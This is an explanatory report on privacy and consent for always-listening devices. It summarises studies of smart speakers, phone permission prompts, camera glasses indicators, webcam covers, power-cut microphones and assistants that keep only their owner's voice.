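Even without speaker labels, a wearer who had dinner with one friend knows who said the things in the summary. Leaving the labels out does more to protect people if the summary reaches an outsider. Deletion also offers only limited protection, because wearers can export summaries to other apps, such as Notes, where Apple's seven-day setting presumably has no effect.

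Both features have legitimate uses. They could greatly help someone who struggles to follow fast speech or to remember what a doctor said. That person could easily tell the doctor about the watch, but no wearer is going to ask permission from the forty other people whose speech the watch picks up that day. A design that depends on wearers asking will mostly pick up people who were never asked.

Apple could reduce the problem by discarding any conversation in which the wearer never speaks. HomeView already recognises its household's voices, so the company has much of the technology. This would have kept the other café customers out of Cox's summaries, and probably the partner's phone call too. Wearers would lose automatic notes on lectures, though they could start those by hand. The change would not have helped the barista, who was talking to Cox and could only have learned about the watch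 if Cox had mentioned it.

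## Surveys and interviews on what people understand about sensing

The café customers whose talk ended up in Cox's watch summaries did nothing about it because they didn't know the watch was listening. People who do nothing about a device in their own home may have noticed it but misunderstand what it does, or they may understand it and accept it. Because all these people behave the same way, it is easy to conclude that nobody minds. Researchers have tried to tell them apart by asking them, and in a few cases by checking what they did.

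### What owners think a speaker hears and keeps

In July 2017, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub had 17 smart-speaker users near an American university keep a diary for a week, then interviewed them at home (*Alexa, Are You Listening?*, 2018). They also interviewed 17 people who had considered getting a speaker but decided against it. The recruitment notices didn't mention privacy.

Users and non-users were both unsure whether a speaker records only commands or everything. The users mostly reassured themselves that no company could store and search that much sound. Lau and colleagues point out that a company could still record everything about one person if someone compelled it to. Eight of the non-users had rejected speakers over privacy. They were uncomfortable with the doubts that users explained away, and they trusted the companies less than users did.

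In February 2019, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019). Participants installed a browser extension that fetched their stored recordings and played up to five of them, chosen at random. The researchers never received the recordings. The design was clever because people judged things they had really said.

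At the time, both companies kept recordings indefinitely unless the owner deleted them. Fifty-six of the 116 owners (48.3%) knew this. Another 48 thought the companies saved the audio only temporarily, five thought they didn't save it at all, and seven weren't sure. One participant was "kind of shocked" to hear their son's voice.

Owners said that more than a tenth of the recordings were accidental, containing noise, a television, or speech not meant for the assistant. The share in the full logs was probably higher, because the extension had already removed recordings that the assistant had marked as mistakes.

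The survey also found objections to human reviewers two months before the uproar over them began. For 31% of their recordings, participants found it unacceptable for an employee to check the quality, compared with 15% for a computer program.

Both studies are dated. Amazon and Google have since added automatic deletion, so the 48% figure reflects what people knew about an old default. Neither study covers assistants built on large language models.

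*Convenience vs. Control* (Campbell, De Clark and colleagues, 2026) analysed five focus groups with 26 Canadians aged 16 to 24. Participants still worried that voice assistants were always listening and wondered where the recordings went. One saw rackets advertised on Facebook Marketplace within about an hour of a conversation and suspected a link. The researchers didn't check such suspicions, so they are evidence only of what people believe. But the belief can affect behaviour, as with another participant who avoids discussing medical matters near a phone.

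Focus groups can't show how common such worries are. People in a group also hear one another's suspicions before voicing their own.

### Mute buttons and recording logs

Lau's participants had a mute button on their speakers, but only 2 of the 17 used it. One of those two mostly pressed it to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Three people didn't know the button existed, and three more knew about it but not how it worked. Two thought it silenced the speaker's voice, like the mute button on a television remote.

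Nine people said their first thought would be to unplug the speaker if they wanted it to stop listening. One explained, "I understand how electricity works". Similarly, one of the young Canadians wasn't sure that the mute button on an Alexa device worked, and another unplugged the speaker.

Users' distrust of mute buttons is reasonable, since nobody can tell how one works by looking at it. A hardware cut-off reassures people only if they know their device has one.

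Owners seldom used the logs for privacy either. Fifteen of Lau's 17 users knew they could review their recordings, and 11 had done so to see what they had said or to find funny exchanges, but only one had deleted something. Of the 116 people in Malkin's larger sample, only 44% knew the review page existed, and about nine had ever deleted a recording. The gap in awareness suggests that Lau's group, most of whom described themselves as early adopters, may not be typical of owners.

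Few owners had deleted any recordings, but when they listened to some of their own and were asked about each one, 45% wanted to delete at least one. They considered permanent storage unacceptable for 47% of the recordings and storage for a week acceptable for 91%. Fewer would actually have deleted anything, because finding the web page for it takes more effort than ticking a box in a survey. But many still had recordings stored that they didn't want kept, often because they didn't know they had a choice. Automatic deletion by default would suit them better than another menu.

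One user in Lau's study suggested telling Alexa not to collect anything for the next few hours. This reverses per-session consent, since the user turns sensing off for a set period instead of on. It would fit the way people live with a speaker, but they would have to remember to ask before a private conversation starts.

### What a phone permission seems to allow

Phone permission dialogs don't fully clear up this confusion, even though they appear when the app needs the sensor. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed permission dialogs to 359 Android and iPhone users and asked what an app could do once someone agreed. Each person answered four questions, drawn at random from a longer list of permissions, and only 22 people (6.1%) got all four right.

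Respondents understood the camera and microphone permissions better than that figure suggests. On Android, 56% gave a fully correct answer about the camera and 52% about the microphone. The list also included permissions such as "Phone" and "Contacts", which cover several things their names don't reveal.

The common mistake about the camera permission was to think that it also let the app read photos already on the phone. About 41% of Android users and 33% of iPhone users believed this. They erred on the side of caution by overestimating the access they would be granting.

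Many people underestimated what the microphone permission allows, which is riskier than overestimating it. Only 63% of Android users and 53% of iPhone users knew that the permission could let an app record in the background. (On Android 9 and later, the app also needs a foreground service.) The others would have given an assistant more access than they realized.

Location permissions had clearer wording. The iPhone's location dialog distinguished "always" from use while the app was open, and 83% of respondents understood that "always" included the background. Shen and colleagues compare this with a 2013 study, done before the dialog made that distinction, in which only 17% of users understood what background apps could do. The two studies used different people and questions, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement, but the comparison supports the case for asking separately about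 background use of the microphone.

The app's developer writes the reason shown in an iPhone permission alert, but 47.5% of iPhone respondents thought it came from the system, and another 7% didn't know. About half of the people who read the reason may therefore mistake a developer's sales pitch for a statement by Apple.

Shen's team also interviewed 20 people about their settings. Sixteen could find the permission controls, but only two reviewed them regularly and eight said they never would. When participants looked at their settings during the interview, five quickly spotted access they hadn't expected, and one asked why WhatsApp had their location.

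The researchers also collected permission settings from 4,636 phones, which is better evidence than these recollections. They did this, with users' agreement, through an Android app they had released for viewing permissions. About 62% of the phones had at least one app that was built for older versions of Android and so received all its permissions at installation. In the survey, 80% of Android respondents knew that people could later withdraw permissions from such an app, but only one of the phone users had done so.

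These were different groups of people, and some of the phone owners may have been happy with the access their apps had. Still, one user out of nearly 2,900 is very few, so knowing that a switch exists evidently doesn't lead people to use it.

### Tape over the lens

People protect themselves when the method is easy enough. For *Users Protect Their Privacy If They Can*, Machuletz, Sendt and colleagues approached 113 people using laptops in libraries, cafés, canteens and trains in and around Münster, Germany, in October 2015. While each person filled in a questionnaire about attitudes, the interviewer quietly noted whether the webcam had a cover. Webcams were covered on 32% of the laptops.

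People who considered covers practical and necessary were more likely to have one. General attitudes to privacy didn't predict covering, though answers to the privacy questions were not very consistent with one another, which makes them a poor measure. Most participants were aged 18 to 29, so the 32% may not hold for other groups.

Machuletz and colleagues didn't ask about webcam indicator lights, so their study can't tell us whether people who cover their webcams distrust the light. Someone who trusts it completely still has a reason to cover the lens, because the light only comes on when the camera does, whereas tape blocks the picture. Others may expect to miss the light, or may never have thought about it.

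Only three participants said they covered their phone's front camera, although the iPhone and Android didn't get camera indicators until several years later. If people covered cameras mainly because they distrusted indicators, they should have covered the camera that had none. Convenience is a likelier explanation, since people use a phone's camera more often and tape gets in the way of the screen.

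Of the people without a webcam cover, 17% had once used one. Most of these former users stopped because they lost the cover or bought a new laptop, not because they had decided the camera was safe.

### People who live with somebody else's device

Lau's team distinguished the person who sets up a speaker from other household members and from visitors, who may not understand how it works. Two of the 17 users had spouses who had set up the speaker. Neither user knew about the mute button, and one didn't know about the recordings. She also felt the speaker favoured her husband's phone. Two people are too few for a general claim, but it makes sense that the person who installs a device learns most about its controls.

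In Malkin and colleagues' survey, someone other than the owner was the main speaker in more than a third of the recordings that owners could play back. The speaker was another household member in 32% of recordings and a guest in 4%.

Owners were often protective of the children and guests who were recorded. Among those who wanted something deleted, 13.5% mentioned a child's voice as a reason and nearly 8% a guest's. But some owners enjoyed having the recordings. One of Lau's users listened to what house sitters had asked the speaker and called it "a little voyeuristic". Another wanted to keep recordings of their children forever, as other parents keep baby pictures.

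All these accounts come from people who use a smart speaker, and Malkin's survey included only those who controlled one. Visitors might describe the same situations differently.

Newer assistants involve other people in more ways. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user. It distinguishes people who share the assistant from non-users, who become involved because the assistant senses a shared room or stores information about them. Such an assistant can mistake a visitor's remark for its owner's instruction. It may also reveal stored information to someone else in the house, or infer something sensitive about a person who has never used it.

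Chen and colleagues included only studies that connected the assistant to an identifiable risk. The review is therefore useful for learning what can go wrong, but it can't show how often visitors run into these problems or how well they understand them.

### Seeing the light on somebody's glasses

With camera glasses, people can fail to notice a signal or fail to understand it, and the two problems need separate remedies. *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello et al., 2024) examined the wearer's perspective through diaries and follow-up interviews with fifteen people, some of them new to camera glasses. According to a summary of the paper, the participants considered the existing indicators ineffective and thought the glasses' ordinary look hid the camera from people who didn't know about it.

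Bhardwaj and colleagues report wearers' complaints that the indicators weren't apparent under certain conditions, so other people could miss them. Wearers also complained that the signal was unfamiliar to other people. Somebody who doesn't know the product can see a light without connecting it to a camera.

Snapchat's Spectacles had a ring of lights that came on during recording. In *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019), wearers reported that people around them noticed the ring and often asked what it was. A brighter ring would not have helped them understand it. However, wearers can't tell someone who missed the light from someone who saw it and said nothing, so laboratory measurements of whether people notice recording lights are still necessary.

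*Mind the Gap* surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China. Only 35% of the wearers and 41% of the bystanders considered the lights sufficient. Among the bystanders, 42% thought the lights were too small and easy to overlook, and 38% said people unfamiliar with the lights wouldn't understand them. Other common objections were that the lights are hard to see in bright surroundings and that some owners cover them on purpose.

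Everyone saw labelled photographs of the light and read what it meant before answering, so the survey can show what informed people think of the design, but not whether they would notice the light in a street.

The answers also depended heavily on the question. Although 41% of bystanders had rated the light sufficient, only 6% said it was enough on its own when choosing extra ways to signal recording. Perhaps many found the light adequate but welcomed more when it was offered. Quoting only one of these figures could make the public seem either fairly satisfied or almost unanimously opposed.

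Answers about imagined behaviour deserve even more caution, because it is easier to say in a questionnaire that you would confront someone than to do it. Depending on the scene, 65–90% of the bystanders said they would do something about a wearer who was recording. Most commonly they would avoid the camera, and between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop. They would also have to notice the glasses first. *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (ConsumerAffairs, 2026) reports on a survey for the company Security.org that measured people's confidence in recognising glasses with a camera, not their ability to do so. Only 20% of American adults were very confident that they could.

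Experience with the glasses seems to ease wearers' privacy concerns more than bystanders'. In the Chinese survey, wearers who knew the glasses best were less concerned about privacy, while bystanders were worried however much they knew. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise found that new users were critical of the glasses and existing users much less so. Wearers may have learned that their fears were exaggerated, or they may have got used to something that should still bother them. Or the most worried people may have stopped wearing the glasses. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

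### Does continued use mean consent?

Digital Trends argued that anyone who buys a smart speaker has already traded privacy for convenience. In Lau's interviews, which offer a rough test of this claim, 11 of the 17 users said they had made that trade or were willing to. Some clearly meant it, including one who called it "a trade off that's worth making". Treating such users as victims of bad design would be condescending.

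Two of the 11, however, had once gone to great trouble to avoid the big technology companies, and had given up because the alternatives took too much time. This is resignation, or going along with something because resisting it seems pointless or too much effort. Several of the others said they were comfortable but also regretted how much privacy people had lost.

The remaining six had not really agreed to a trade. Five tried not to think about privacy, and one had never connected it with smart speakers until the interview. Three of the 17 had received their speakers as gifts. Yet all 17 used a speaker at home, so a company looking at its usage figures would have counted them all as willing customers.

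The groups also overlap. Lau and colleagues list one participant among those who avoided the subject and also quote that person as an example of acceptance: "I wish we did, but I guess I've come to understand". People can feel both ways about a device, and an interview records only the feelings they mention.

Using a device is stronger evidence of consent when people could easily have refused it. A smart speaker is a luxury, and eight of the non-users went without one to protect their privacy. One of them pointed out that people don't have that choice with a phone. An informed owner's decision to keep a speaker is therefore better evidence of consent than the same person's decision to keep a phone.

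The young Canadians described even less choice. One said, about apps for school, "I just have to accept". Another expected companies to listen no matter what anyone did. But some refused microphone access or deleted apps that asked for too much, and one had disconnected the microphone inside a phone and used a Bluetooth one for calls. Another participant didn't much care what companies did with the data.

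Campbell and colleagues think that unreadable policies and hidden settings lower people's confidence, which stops them from protecting themselves. This is plausible, since some participants said they didn't know where to find the settings. The reverse is also possible, because people who see no point in protecting their privacy have little reason to learn the menus. The researchers are running a larger survey to test their model, but a survey can't easily show which came first unless it follows the same people over time.

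Continued use is even weaker evidence of acceptance when the terms change. Echo owners who had chosen to keep their commands off Amazon's servers lost that option in 2025. Those who kept talking to the speaker may have accepted the change, or they may just have relied on it to control their lights.

The argument barely applies to bystanders, who neither bought the device nor use it. In *Mind the Gap*, 35% of bystanders said they would passively accept a colleague's recording in a meeting, compared with 10–15% in most other settings. This is probably because they have more to lose by objecting at work, rather than because they care less about privacy there. *See Me If You Can* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders, notes that most protections for bystanders rely on opting out. To opt out, a person has to notice the device, understand it and feel free to object, so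 a bystander may stay silent because any one of these conditions was not met.

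## Tests of other ways to ask for and control access

Few people in the surveys ever went back to change a permission or delete a recording. Two studies of Android phones show why having the system prompt people about these choices more often doesn't work well on its own.

### Warnings that few people read

Early Android phones showed a list of permissions before each installation. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested how well this worked. They surveyed 308 people recruited through advertisements in Android apps. In a laboratory, they interviewed 25 others and watched them install an app. In each study, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the permissions existed.

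The survey also included three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3% of respondents answered all three correctly. The researchers themselves had the wrong answer to the camera question when they wrote it, because they did not yet know that every Android app could view and edit stored photographs without any permission.

The warnings did help some people. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that this attentive minority could protect other users by writing reviews. That might work for an app that treats all its users alike, but only the people in the room can judge how to answer a prompt about a particular conversation.

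### Five thousand prompts a day

Android now asks when an app first needs a sensor, but a stricter system would ask at every use. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, collected the figures needed to estimate what that would be like. They lent modified Android phones to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The phones logged every app request for protected data and occasionally took a screenshot.

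The researchers concentrated on 12 permissions that an earlier team had singled out for prompts while an app is running, including those for location, text messages and browser history. On average, they counted 213 requests an hour for each person. With a prompt for each one, the daily total would be:

213 × 24 = 5,112 prompts

The researchers' daily totals show that apps received sensitive data 5,111 times a day, or about once every 17 seconds, day and night. If the owner had to answer a prompt each time, and each prompt took five seconds to read and answer, they would spend about seven hours a day on them. Counting checks that revealed nothing sensitive, such as whether Wi-Fi was on, the total was 11,598. Prompts for all of these would take 16 hours, or most people's entire waking day.

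These figures come from old phones and old apps, and location made up about 90% of the accesses. The 12 permissions also don't include the camera or microphone. For the camera, Wijesekera and colleagues report only that apps running out of sight accessed it about once a day per person. One prompt a day would be bearable, and it would cover a use that many owners would want to know about.

The burden of asking every time depends on how the software uses the sensor. An always-present assistant is an awkward case because its microphone access may never stop. One prompt covers the whole day if the system treats that as a single access, but the user again gets many prompts if it divides the sound into smaller requests, such as one for each remark.

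Asking only once, by contrast, can let through requests that users would refuse. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app requested data. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. More than half of the unwanted requests seemed unrelated to the app's purpose, such as an alarm clock's request for the user's location.

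The 35% may be too high, because blocking a request in a questionnaire has no consequences, while in real use it can stop an app from working. Wijesekera and colleagues mention an earlier tool that withheld data or supplied fake data, which broke a third of the apps its designers tested. Even so, people clearly object to some uses by apps they have chosen to install, and they couldn't pick those out from 5,000 prompts a day. They would soon develop **prompt fatigue**, where people see so many requests, most of them harmless, that they approve the rest without thinking.

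### An assistant that offers help unasked

*Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022) is the closest test of permissions for an always-present assistant. The assistant, Alva, listened to conversations and displayed suggestions that nobody had requested. A researcher played the part of the software, listening over a video call, searching the web and pasting the results into a shared screen that stood in for a smart display. Suggestions appeared roughly 5 to 25 seconds after the relevant remark.

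The 46 participants came in pairs who already knew each other, and about half of the pairs were spouses or partners. Each pair talked about cooking dinner, then a weekend, then a holiday. The researchers had a specific system in mind, in which a request would work like this:

1. Someone asks whether it is warm in Hawaii.
2. A weather app hears the remark inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that prevents it from sending anything out freely.
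3. The app picks out the word it needs to send, "Hawaii".
4. A bell sounds, and the display asks whether the weather app may share that word.
5. If someone says "allow", the word goes to the app's server.

The apps in this design hear everything. The permission controls only what they send, so it can't help people who object to the listening itself.

Malkin and colleagues compared three ways of controlling access. The first asked every time and ran for five minutes. The other two ran for ten minutes each, in random order. "Rules" added "always allow" and "always deny", which applied to one app and one kind of information, such as the weather app and place names. "Learning" asked once or twice for each app and then simulated having learned the owner's preferences, without using an algorithm. The researchers doubted that the language technology of the time could learn them. Today's language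 models make this far more plausible, but because the learning was simulated, the experiment can't show how often a real system would guess wrongly.

### What people allowed

Participants approved most requests. When they refused, it was usually because they didn't need the suggestion, such as directions to a place they already knew. A real Learning system might wrongly treat such a refusal as "never share this" when the user only meant "I don't need this now".

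In every session, the researchers also included a request from an app that had no reason to be listening. The apps offered celebrity gossip, bedtime stories and control of a smart lightbulb, and each asked for the last thing somebody had said. Participants allowed fewer than a quarter of these requests. Most thought the assistant had made a mistake, and one compared the requests to "when Siri gets stuff wrong". Someone who thinks an app is faulty will refuse the request, but has little reason to suspect the app of collecting data.

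The refusals are the best evidence for runtime permissions in this kind of assistant, though the test was fairly easy. Each bad app was new and plainly out of place, so it always produced a prompt. A harder case would be an app that already had approval. A weather app with standing permission to receive place names could also learn the name of the clinic somebody is visiting, and neither Rules nor Learning would necessarily prompt the user again. Malkin and colleagues attribute the wrong approvals mainly to inattention and some habituation, which appeared within 25 minutes of use.

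### How they judged the prompts

Every participant found the first version annoying, including those who wanted more control. One said, "That's going to get on people's nerves, okay?" A slight majority preferred Learning over Rules. Those who chose Rules liked making the decisions themselves or distrusted the automation.

Nearly half of the participants found something about Rules confusing. Some couldn't tell whether "always allow" applied to the app or to the words they had just spoken. One person assumed that the approval was "good for just that day", similar to per-session consent, and would have unknowingly granted permanent access.

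Participants could review the decisions that Rules and Learning had made for them, but only a minority did, mostly out of curiosity. The researchers then described a fourth option, which would approve everything and let people check afterwards. Many preferred it to all three versions they had tried, presumably because it would never interrupt them. But owners of smart speakers seldom use the recording logs they already have, so the most popular design could also protect people least.

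A little under half of the participants said the permissions helped them trust the assistant. But when the researchers asked about reading a credit card number aloud near it, only one person thought the permissions alone would be enough protection. Others said they would leave the room or unplug the device. Some worried about Alva itself, but the permissions restricted only the apps running on it.

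The prompts gave bystanders little protection. Both people in a pair could see the display, which is better than a dialog that only a phone's owner sees. But either of them could approve sharing what the other had said, and a visitor's remark could reach an app in the same way. A real device might also mistake other speech for "allow", as the Echo in Portland apparently mistook a family's conversation for confirmation. That problem couldn't arise in the experiment, because a person was interpreting the answers.

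### Listening for one conversation at a time

Malkin and colleagues recommend that people turn on this kind of listening for a particular conversation or a short period. During that time, the system would approve requests automatically, and people could review them afterwards. The assistant would still ask before doing anything with consequences, such as buying a ticket or messaging a friend. Participants worried more about such actions than about what happened to their data.

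This is per-session consent, and it addresses prompt fatigue by replacing dozens of decisions with one. However, the researchers didn't test it, and their account of the demand for it is inconsistent. They write in their recommendations that most participants were uncomfortable with continuous listening, but report in their results that only a couple objected to it in general and that, on the whole, it didn't bother people.

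Five participants admitted they would forget to turn the listening off, so a session would have to end automatically. The experiment doesn't show when it should end, and it can't show whether people would bother to start one.

### Fewer prompts, or none

Other designs are meant to avoid the prompt, either by having the system infer what people want or by making access depend on something they do. The table compares five of them.

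| Design | Burden on the user | Protection for bystanders | If an automatic decision is wrong | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for kinds of speech | Answering a four-choice prompt and remembering the rule | Very little; their words can match a rule too | An app receives words the owner would have withheld | Simulation over video calls |
| Looking at the speaker or raising one's voice | Small, for people who can do it | Less capture of ordinary talk, but no say in it | The speaker hears talk not meant for it, or misses a request | Laboratory |
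| Webcam cover that closes itself | Pressing a button to open it; charging it | Outside the design's aims | The picture disappears during a call, or the lens stays clear afterwards | Videos shown to participants |
| Microphone that runs only when its case is open | Opening and closing the case | They can see the case, if they know what it means | The case makes no automatic decisions, but the owner may leave it open | Laboratory, partly simulated |
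| Capture of the owner's voice only | Small; occasional requests for approval | The system discards most of their speech after checking it | The system keeps a bystander's words or loses the owner's | Recorded and invented conversations |

One way to ask less often is to repeat the question only when circumstances have changed. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes a system that learns when a person is comfortable sharing data with an app and does not ask again in similar situations. The 131 participants in its field study wanted to block 60% of the requests they were asked about. The most useful signs that circumstances had changed were which app was on the screen and whether the requesting app was visible.

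Those clues work less well for an assistant, because software that listens in the background is rarely visible and a smart speaker may have no screen. The natural substitute is the content of the conversation, which the Rules design uses, but the system has to analyse a conversation before it can decide that it is private.

A deliberate act avoids that difficulty. Felt and colleagues describe a proposal to build the permission into something the user already does, instead of adding a warning. For example, pressing a shutter button both takes the picture and permits it. *Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have tried gaze and a loud voice as triggers for smart speakers.

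Looking at a device to activate it takes less effort than answering a permission prompt, because people already look at whoever they are talking to. But a smart speaker needs another sensor to detect gaze, and people may raise their voices in an argument without meaning to give the device access. Neither trigger would suit everyone who depends on voice control. Do and colleagues add that people would still have to trust the manufacturer's claim that the microphone was otherwise inactive.

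### A webcam cover that closes itself

A physical cover removes the need to trust the maker, but only if someone remembers to close it. In *Smart Webcam Cover* (2021), Do, Park and colleagues surveyed 200 Americans who used webcam covers. Even though these people cared enough to use a cover, 61.5% could recall a specific, recent occasion when they had forgotten to cover the camera and would have wanted it covered. The survey question didn't measure how often they forgot, and people who forgot without noticing couldn't have reported it.

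The researchers built a thin-film lens cover that responds to the laptop's camera light. The film is opaque without power, so the camera is blocked if the battery runs out. In an early version, the cover opened when the light came on and closed when it went off. One participant pointed out that an intruder who could turn on the light could also open the cover. The final version still closes automatically, but it opens only when the user presses a button.

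This combination makes sense because a cover that closes too soon only interrupts a call, and the user can press the button again, whereas one that opens by itself can expose somebody who is getting dressed. The safeguard is incomplete because the film could stay clear after a call if the sensor wrongly detected a light.

Twenty people compared videos of the final version of the automatic cover with videos of a manual one. Fifteen rated the automatic cover higher for being closed when they wanted it closed, and three rated it lower. The participants saw no clear difference in how completely the two covers blocked the lens. All 20 had previously forgotten to close a cover, and none used the device for this comparison. The ratings therefore show that the idea appeals to forgetful people, but not how the device would perform over six months on a desk, especially since it needs recharging about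 once a day.

The cover suits video calls and assistant sessions that end with the camera light going off. It would be much less useful for ambient capture. If an assistant's light stayed on all day, the cover would never get the signal to close. On a device such as HomeView, whose light is off while it looks for familiar faces, the cover would block the camera and disable that feature.

Do and colleagues' film protects a laptop's owner from a remote intruder, and they deliberately left bystanders out. Some participants doubted they would notice the film changing even on their own laptop, and a visitor across the room would be less likely to notice it.

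### A microphone with its power visibly cut

Covering a microphone doesn't reliably block sound, so *Powering for Privacy* proposes cutting the microphone's power instead. Its prototype, Candid Mic, is a small wireless microphone in a hinged case. Opening the case exposes light-sensitive cells that supply power and joins the wires that run through the hinge. Closing it blocks the light and separates the wires where the user can see them. A small display turns green when it has power and magenta when it doesn't.

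Do and colleagues had 16 people with privacy concerns try Candid Mic and an Amazon Echo Dot in a laboratory. Fourteen were more confident that Candid Mic couldn't hear them when muted, and one was more confident in the Echo. The median confidence ratings were 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo. Participants said that seeing the broken connection reassured them, even when they knew little about electronics.

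Amazon says that the Echo's mute button also disconnects the microphone in hardware. The researchers didn't tell participants this, and they acknowledge that the omission could have lowered the Echo's ratings. Part of the difference in ratings may come from what participants were told, not from the hinge.

A more serious problem with treating the ratings as evidence of protection is that people can feel sure about a microphone they can see while another one is in the room, as the experiment demonstrated. The prototype worked only under precise conditions, so the researchers simulated it. A hidden microphone picked up what participants said, and a colleague behind a one-way mirror passed their commands to Alexa while the case was open. A concealed battery powered the display. One participant suspected that the visible wires "could be deception", and they partly were. The simulation was a legitimate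 way to test an unfinished device, and the researchers explained it afterwards.

Candid Mic requires more of its owner than a wake word does. It can't respond until somebody opens the case, and it needs light, so it would be no use to a person calling for help in the dark. It also stays on until somebody closes it. Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify this as a weakness in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* and suggest adding an automatic shut-off. Without one, people are likely to forget to close the case, just as they forget to close their webcam covers.

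Bystanders can see an open or closed case more easily than a small light. Do and colleagues mention an online study with virtual prototypes in which physically disconnecting a microphone's power wire helped people trust the controls. Their own 2026 paper covers only devices that people own and operate themselves. A dinner guest may understand what an open case means but still feel unable to reach across the table and close it.

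Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues tested prototypes with 24 households. Their PowerCut device cuts the power to an existing smart speaker, and their Obfuscator prevents its microphones from recording. Cutting the power gives the same assurance as unplugging the speaker, but users don't have to reach the socket. Do and colleagues point out that the speaker has to restart after its power is cut before anyone can use it, and that devices that rely on jamming sounds may let some speech through.

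### Keeping only the owner's voice

All these controls leave the decision to the owner. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents CONCORD, a system that tries to protect the other people in a conversation automatically. Software on the owner's phone checks who is speaking and keeps only the owner's words. In the café where Cox's watch summarised other customers' conversations, such a system would have aimed to keep only Cox's half of the chat with the barista.

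One side of a conversation is often useless on its own. If Alice suggests meeting at eight and Bob replies "See you there", Bob's assistant, which hears only him, has neither the time nor the place. CONCORD first looks for the missing details in Bob's location, calendar and earlier remarks. If that fails, it asks Alice's assistant, which shares or withholds the information depending on how sensitive it is and how close the two people seem to be.

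Srivastava and colleagues tested the voice check on two-second segments of recordings from 232 YouTube videos. They report that it wrongly accepted another speaker 0.8% of the time, correctly accepted the owner 99.2% of the time, and wrongly rejected the owner about 12% of the time. The last two figures can't both be right, because they should add up to 100%. If the 12% is correct, the system recognised the owner about 88% of the time.

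The 0.8% is the important figure for bystanders. Suppose that other people talk near the owner for four hours a day and that the rate holds outside the test. The system would then keep about two minutes of their speech:

4 hours × 60 minutes × 0.008 ≈ 1.9 minutes

That is far better than keeping all four hours. But a sister or son who sounds like the owner could account for most of the mistakes, and background noise or people talking over one another could raise the rate. The researchers chose a strict setting to protect bystanders, which also drops some of the owner's words. A 12% loss would remove about seven minutes from each hour of the owner's speech, and could include a "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence.

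The voice check limits what the system keeps, but the microphone still picks up everyone, and the software has to process a stranger's voice to reject it. The owner's side of a conversation can also reveal a good deal about the other person, even if the system never stores that person's voice, as when the owner tells a friend "I'm so sorry about the diagnosis."

In the exchange between assistants, CONCORD estimates how close two people are from the way they talk, using clues such as first names, titles and words like "babe". If it classifies them as intimate, its rules allow it to reveal even highly sensitive information without asking. In tests on invented conversations between two people, it withheld information in 97% of the cases where the researchers' rules required it to, but couples may not accept those rules. Several pairs in the Alva experiment worried about an assistant revealing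 secrets within the household, such as a surprise party.

No one has yet used CONCORD through a day of real conversations. Its exchange also requires the other person to have a compatible assistant. Someone without one avoids the questions but cannot check whether the owner's phone discarded their voice.
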